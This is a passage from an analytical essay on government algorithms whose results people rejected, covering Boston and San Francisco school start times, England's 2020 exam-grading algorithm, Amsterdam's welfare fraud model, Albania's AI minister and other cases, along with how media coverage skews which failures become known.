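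The people photographed at a meeting are a poor guide to what everyone else thought. The Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan, on behalf of families it was meant to help. In a letter, the branch said that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, and would struggle with a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55. After-school care for two children at one Boston YMCA already cost over $700 a month, about a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

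This objection exposes a gap in the district's measure of fairness. Officials checked whether each group got its share of good start times, but not how much harder a change would be for a cleaner who can't leave work at 1:15 than for a lawyer who can. A plan could therefore score as perfectly fair and still put the heaviest burden on the poorest families. I think that would be the best example of an omitted value in this case.

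Officials made all of this worse by publishing the plan only nine months before it was due to start and giving families no way to appeal their school's time. A district official later told K-12 Dive that parents needed more engagement to understand the trade-offs. But better explanation might not have been enough, since a parent who fully understands why her six-year-old must start at 7:15 may still refuse.

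Boston therefore only partly meets the three conditions for divergence. The software worked as intended and met its goals on paper, though the district never put the timetable into practice. It is doubtful that informed people rejected the result, because the protesters knew their new start times but mostly didn't know the alternatives, and nobody systematically asked the families who would have gained.

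Ordinary correction was fast but crude. The district could have added a penalty for disruption and run the software again, as the theory of revising goals would suggest, but it went back to the old timetable, with its early starts for teenagers. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* notes that the committee's policy of setting start times by measurable objectives had been approved, even though the times stayed the same.

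### San Francisco's second attempt

Delarue and Martin got another chance in December 2020, when San Francisco's school district asked for help with its own start times. They worked with Zhen Lian of Yale. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, describes what they changed. They used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time the software took to produce a timetable from about 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. They also looked for timetables that were good enough rather than the best. That left a few thousand options, which officials could explore in a Google spreadsheet by ticking boxes for the constraints they cared about.

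The speed mattered because it let officials find out what they wanted by looking at results. Someone who ticked a box to align the finishing times of neighbouring schools could see at once how this affected the bus budget, then keep or drop the change. By April 2021 the district had chosen three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, replacing as many as 18. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the team's paper, reports that all 133 schools changed their schedules that year and that the district saves over $5 million a year on buses.

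The public response was mild approval. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) says that a majority approved in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff. Patel (2023), in *Surprise?*, a student poster on the survey, counts only 6,304 responses, so the larger figure is probably the number of people the district contacted. Average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5, where 3 is neutral. It depended heavily on whether parents got the time they wanted:

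| Start time the parent got | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

Black families averaged 2.98, and Asian families 3.41. Patel also found that satisfaction fell by about 0.03 points for each minute that a school's start moved later. This supports the idea that people dislike disruption, but the result was only weakly significant, and some parents may have disliked the later hour itself.

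San Francisco had advantages unrelated to software. A California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 from 2022, so the district, unlike Boston's, could not keep its old timetable. Schools were teaching online when the district made its choice, and families had to rebuild their routines anyway. The changes may also have been smaller than Boston's. Nobody can tell from one city how much of the calm was due to the spreadsheet. Officials ticked the boxes, so the tool helped them discover their own priorities more directly than it helped parents discover theirs.

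A language model might let parents do the same without learning to use a spreadsheet. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested this in *Let's Have a Conversation* on a small version of the problem, with ten San Francisco schools and 59,049 possible timetables. Language models played principals, parents and bus planners, each with a hidden formula for what they wanted, and talked to an AI that could run the optimiser. The simulated people reached their best timetable in 65 per cent of conversations, compared with 17 per cent when they had to explain everything in a single message.

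That is good evidence that a goal stated once, at the start, leaves a lot out, even when the speaker tries to be complete. But each simulated parent had a fixed formula from the start, and each conversation served one person. A real parent may not know what she values until she has lived with a 7:50 start for a month, and the timetable she prefers may be the worst one for her neighbour.

### England's exam grades in 2020

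In England, unlike in Boston, people rejected an algorithm's results after they had been issued. The government cancelled the summer exams of 2020 because of the pandemic, and the education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers supplied a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most large classes, Ofqual's algorithm ignored the teachers' grades and used only the ranking. It took the school's past results in the subject, adjusted them if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

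Suppose that over the past three years, 10 per cent of a school's physics pupils got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 15 per cent a D, while 5 per cent failed. Nobody got an A*, the top grade. If this year's class of 20 has a similar record, the algorithm gives out two As, six Bs, eight Cs, three Ds and one fail. The girl ranked first gets an A even if she is the best physicist the school has ever had, and the boy ranked last fails even if his teacher was sure he would pass. A class with a stronger record would get better grades, but one exceptional pupil could hardly change its grades.

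In a class of five, the girl would probably have kept her teacher's A*, because Ofqual thought such small numbers made the statistics unreliable. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points that year, compared with about 2 points at comprehensives.

When A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' assessments. Pupils protested, and four days later the government let them keep their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. The algorithm had come fairly close to its goal. It awarded an A or A* to about 28 per cent of entries, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019. Teachers would have given those grades to about 38 per cent.

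In ordinary years, examiners in England also kept national results fairly steady from year to year so that an A would mean roughly the same thing, and pupils had accepted this. But a pupil's rank then depended on her own exam paper. In 2020, nothing she did after March could change her grade, and her school's past results limited what she could get. People objected to the method of placing individuals, which was not part of the goal for the national distribution.

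This case meets the conditions for divergence better than the other cases here. The algorithm did what Ofqual had designed it to do, and many objectors understood the feature they objected to. Doubts remain because the government reversed the policy before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful, and because the people who benefited from steady grades were hard to find and ask. They included pupils in other years, whose As would now be worth less to employers.

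The value at stake was fairly explicit, however. Being judged on their own work is one of the first things pupils would expect from an exam, and a parliamentary committee had warned in July that the system could be unfair to disadvantaged pupils. Officials knew about the objection but underestimated it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam took more care than most cities to make its welfare AI fair. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to help officials decide which to investigate. The city left out nationality and gender, consulted experts and tested for bias. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others,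 so the developers reweighted its training data.

What counts as fair here depends on which error one measures. Suppose 1,000 applicants were born in the Netherlands and 1,000 abroad. Of these applications, 100 in the first group and 200 in the second contain a serious error, perhaps because the forms are harder in a second language. A model catches 60 per cent of the bad applications in each group and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good ones:

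| | Born in the Netherlands | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of the group flagged | 15% | 20% |
| Share of good applications flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 60% | 40% |

Honest applicants in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, so by that standard the model is fair. But a campaigner could object that it flags more immigrants, and someone born in the Netherlands could object that flags against Dutch-born applicants are wrong more often. If the city improved the model for Dutch-born applicants until only 40 per cent of their flags were wrong, it would wrongly flag 40 of them instead of 90. An honest applicant born abroad would then be more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one born in the Netherlands. Researchers proved in 2016 that when the groups' true rates differ, no score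 can meet all such standards, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

The reweighted model looked fairer in tests, so the city tried it on real applications in 2023. The model was again biased, but this time against Dutch nationals and women, whom it wrongly flagged more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding the applications worth investigating, and the city ended the project.

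Smart Check therefore doesn't meet the first condition for divergence, because it didn't achieve its goal. The more interesting objection came from Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits. Its members opposed the project whatever fairness measure it used, because they thought the city was treating people who needed help as suspects. A perfect model would, if anything, have strengthened this objection, since it would have been better at a job they didn't want done.

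The city could have used much of the same data to train a model to find people who were entitled to more money than they had claimed. Whether to look for overpayments or underpayments is a political choice that no extra term in a fraud model's formula can settle, and officials had made it before the developers wrote any code.

### What governments have given to AI

These algorithms ranked, graded or scheduled, and people decided when to use them. Albania says it has gone much further. In January 2025 its government launched Diella, an assistant on its public services website. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make the tenders entirely free of corruption.

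Diella's authority is unclear from its title. The decree behind the title made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and Reuters reported that the government gave no details of how humans would oversee it. AFP quoted official figures that Diella had helped issue 36,600 documents and provide nearly 1,000 services, but these came from its earlier work on the website, so they are not evidence that it can judge a tender or that procurement has become less corrupt.

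An incorruptible AI might still do little to reduce corruption if officials write the specifications it applies. Suppose an official wants his cousin's firm to build a road. He could require ten years' experience with an unusual kind of asphalt, which only the cousin has. An AI that applied this specification honestly would give the cousin the contract every time. To find out whether corruption had fallen, a researcher would need to compare prices and the number of bidders before and after the AI was introduced, and check who wrote the specifications.

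Other governments have given AI less prominent jobs, some with results that outsiders can examine. In 2025 the British government reported that its software for sorting replies to public consultations had analysed over 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation and found nearly the same themes as officials did. Such software could help a council notice complaints it hadn't thought to ask about, but because it looks for common themes, it may overlook a problem that only one person mentions.

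ProPublica reported in 2025 that an engineer working for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had used a language model to identify contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The model processed only the beginning of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. These errors made the advice worse for reasons unrelated to the goal, so they aren't divergence. Officials had the final say over cancellations, but how much protection that gave depended on whether they had time to read the contracts themselves.

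The case most worth watching is probably a Medicare pilot that the US government set up to begin in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary, and the government pays them a share of the spending they avert. The rules require a licensed clinician to make any refusal. The companies have a computable goal and a financial stake in meeting it, and patients may never learn that they would have benefited from a treatment they were refused. Judging whether the pilot works will require tracking what happens to the patients whose treatment the companies refuse, as well as the savings.

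These cases are evidence about AI that drafts, sorts and recommends under human officials, some of whom may rely on it more than one would expect from the rules. No AI in these cases has the legal power to set policy for a population.

### Which cases reach the newspapers

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. Suppose governments run 1,000 algorithms and 50 fail badly. If journalists report nine in ten of the failures and one in fifty of the rest, they will cover 45 failures and 19 successes. A reader who relied on this coverage would conclude that about 70 per cent of public algorithms fail badly, when the true figure is 5 per cent. Coverage can also understate failure, because journalists can't report harm that nobody notices.

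The same team built both of Boston's tools in the same year, but the tools have received uneven public attention. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district used the routing tool two years running, yet that tool is much less prominent in public accounts than the timetable, which was never used. The routing tool had a narrow goal that few people dispute, and human planners could correct it one stop at a time. The timetable redistributed something that families valued and that the district could not give to everyone.

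But even this comparison relies on accounts by the tools' builders, who had reasons to report their successes. A company founded by Bertsimas was at one point in talks with almost 30 other school districts. A fairer estimate of how often such projects go wrong would follow every district in a group like that, including the ones where nothing newsworthy happened.
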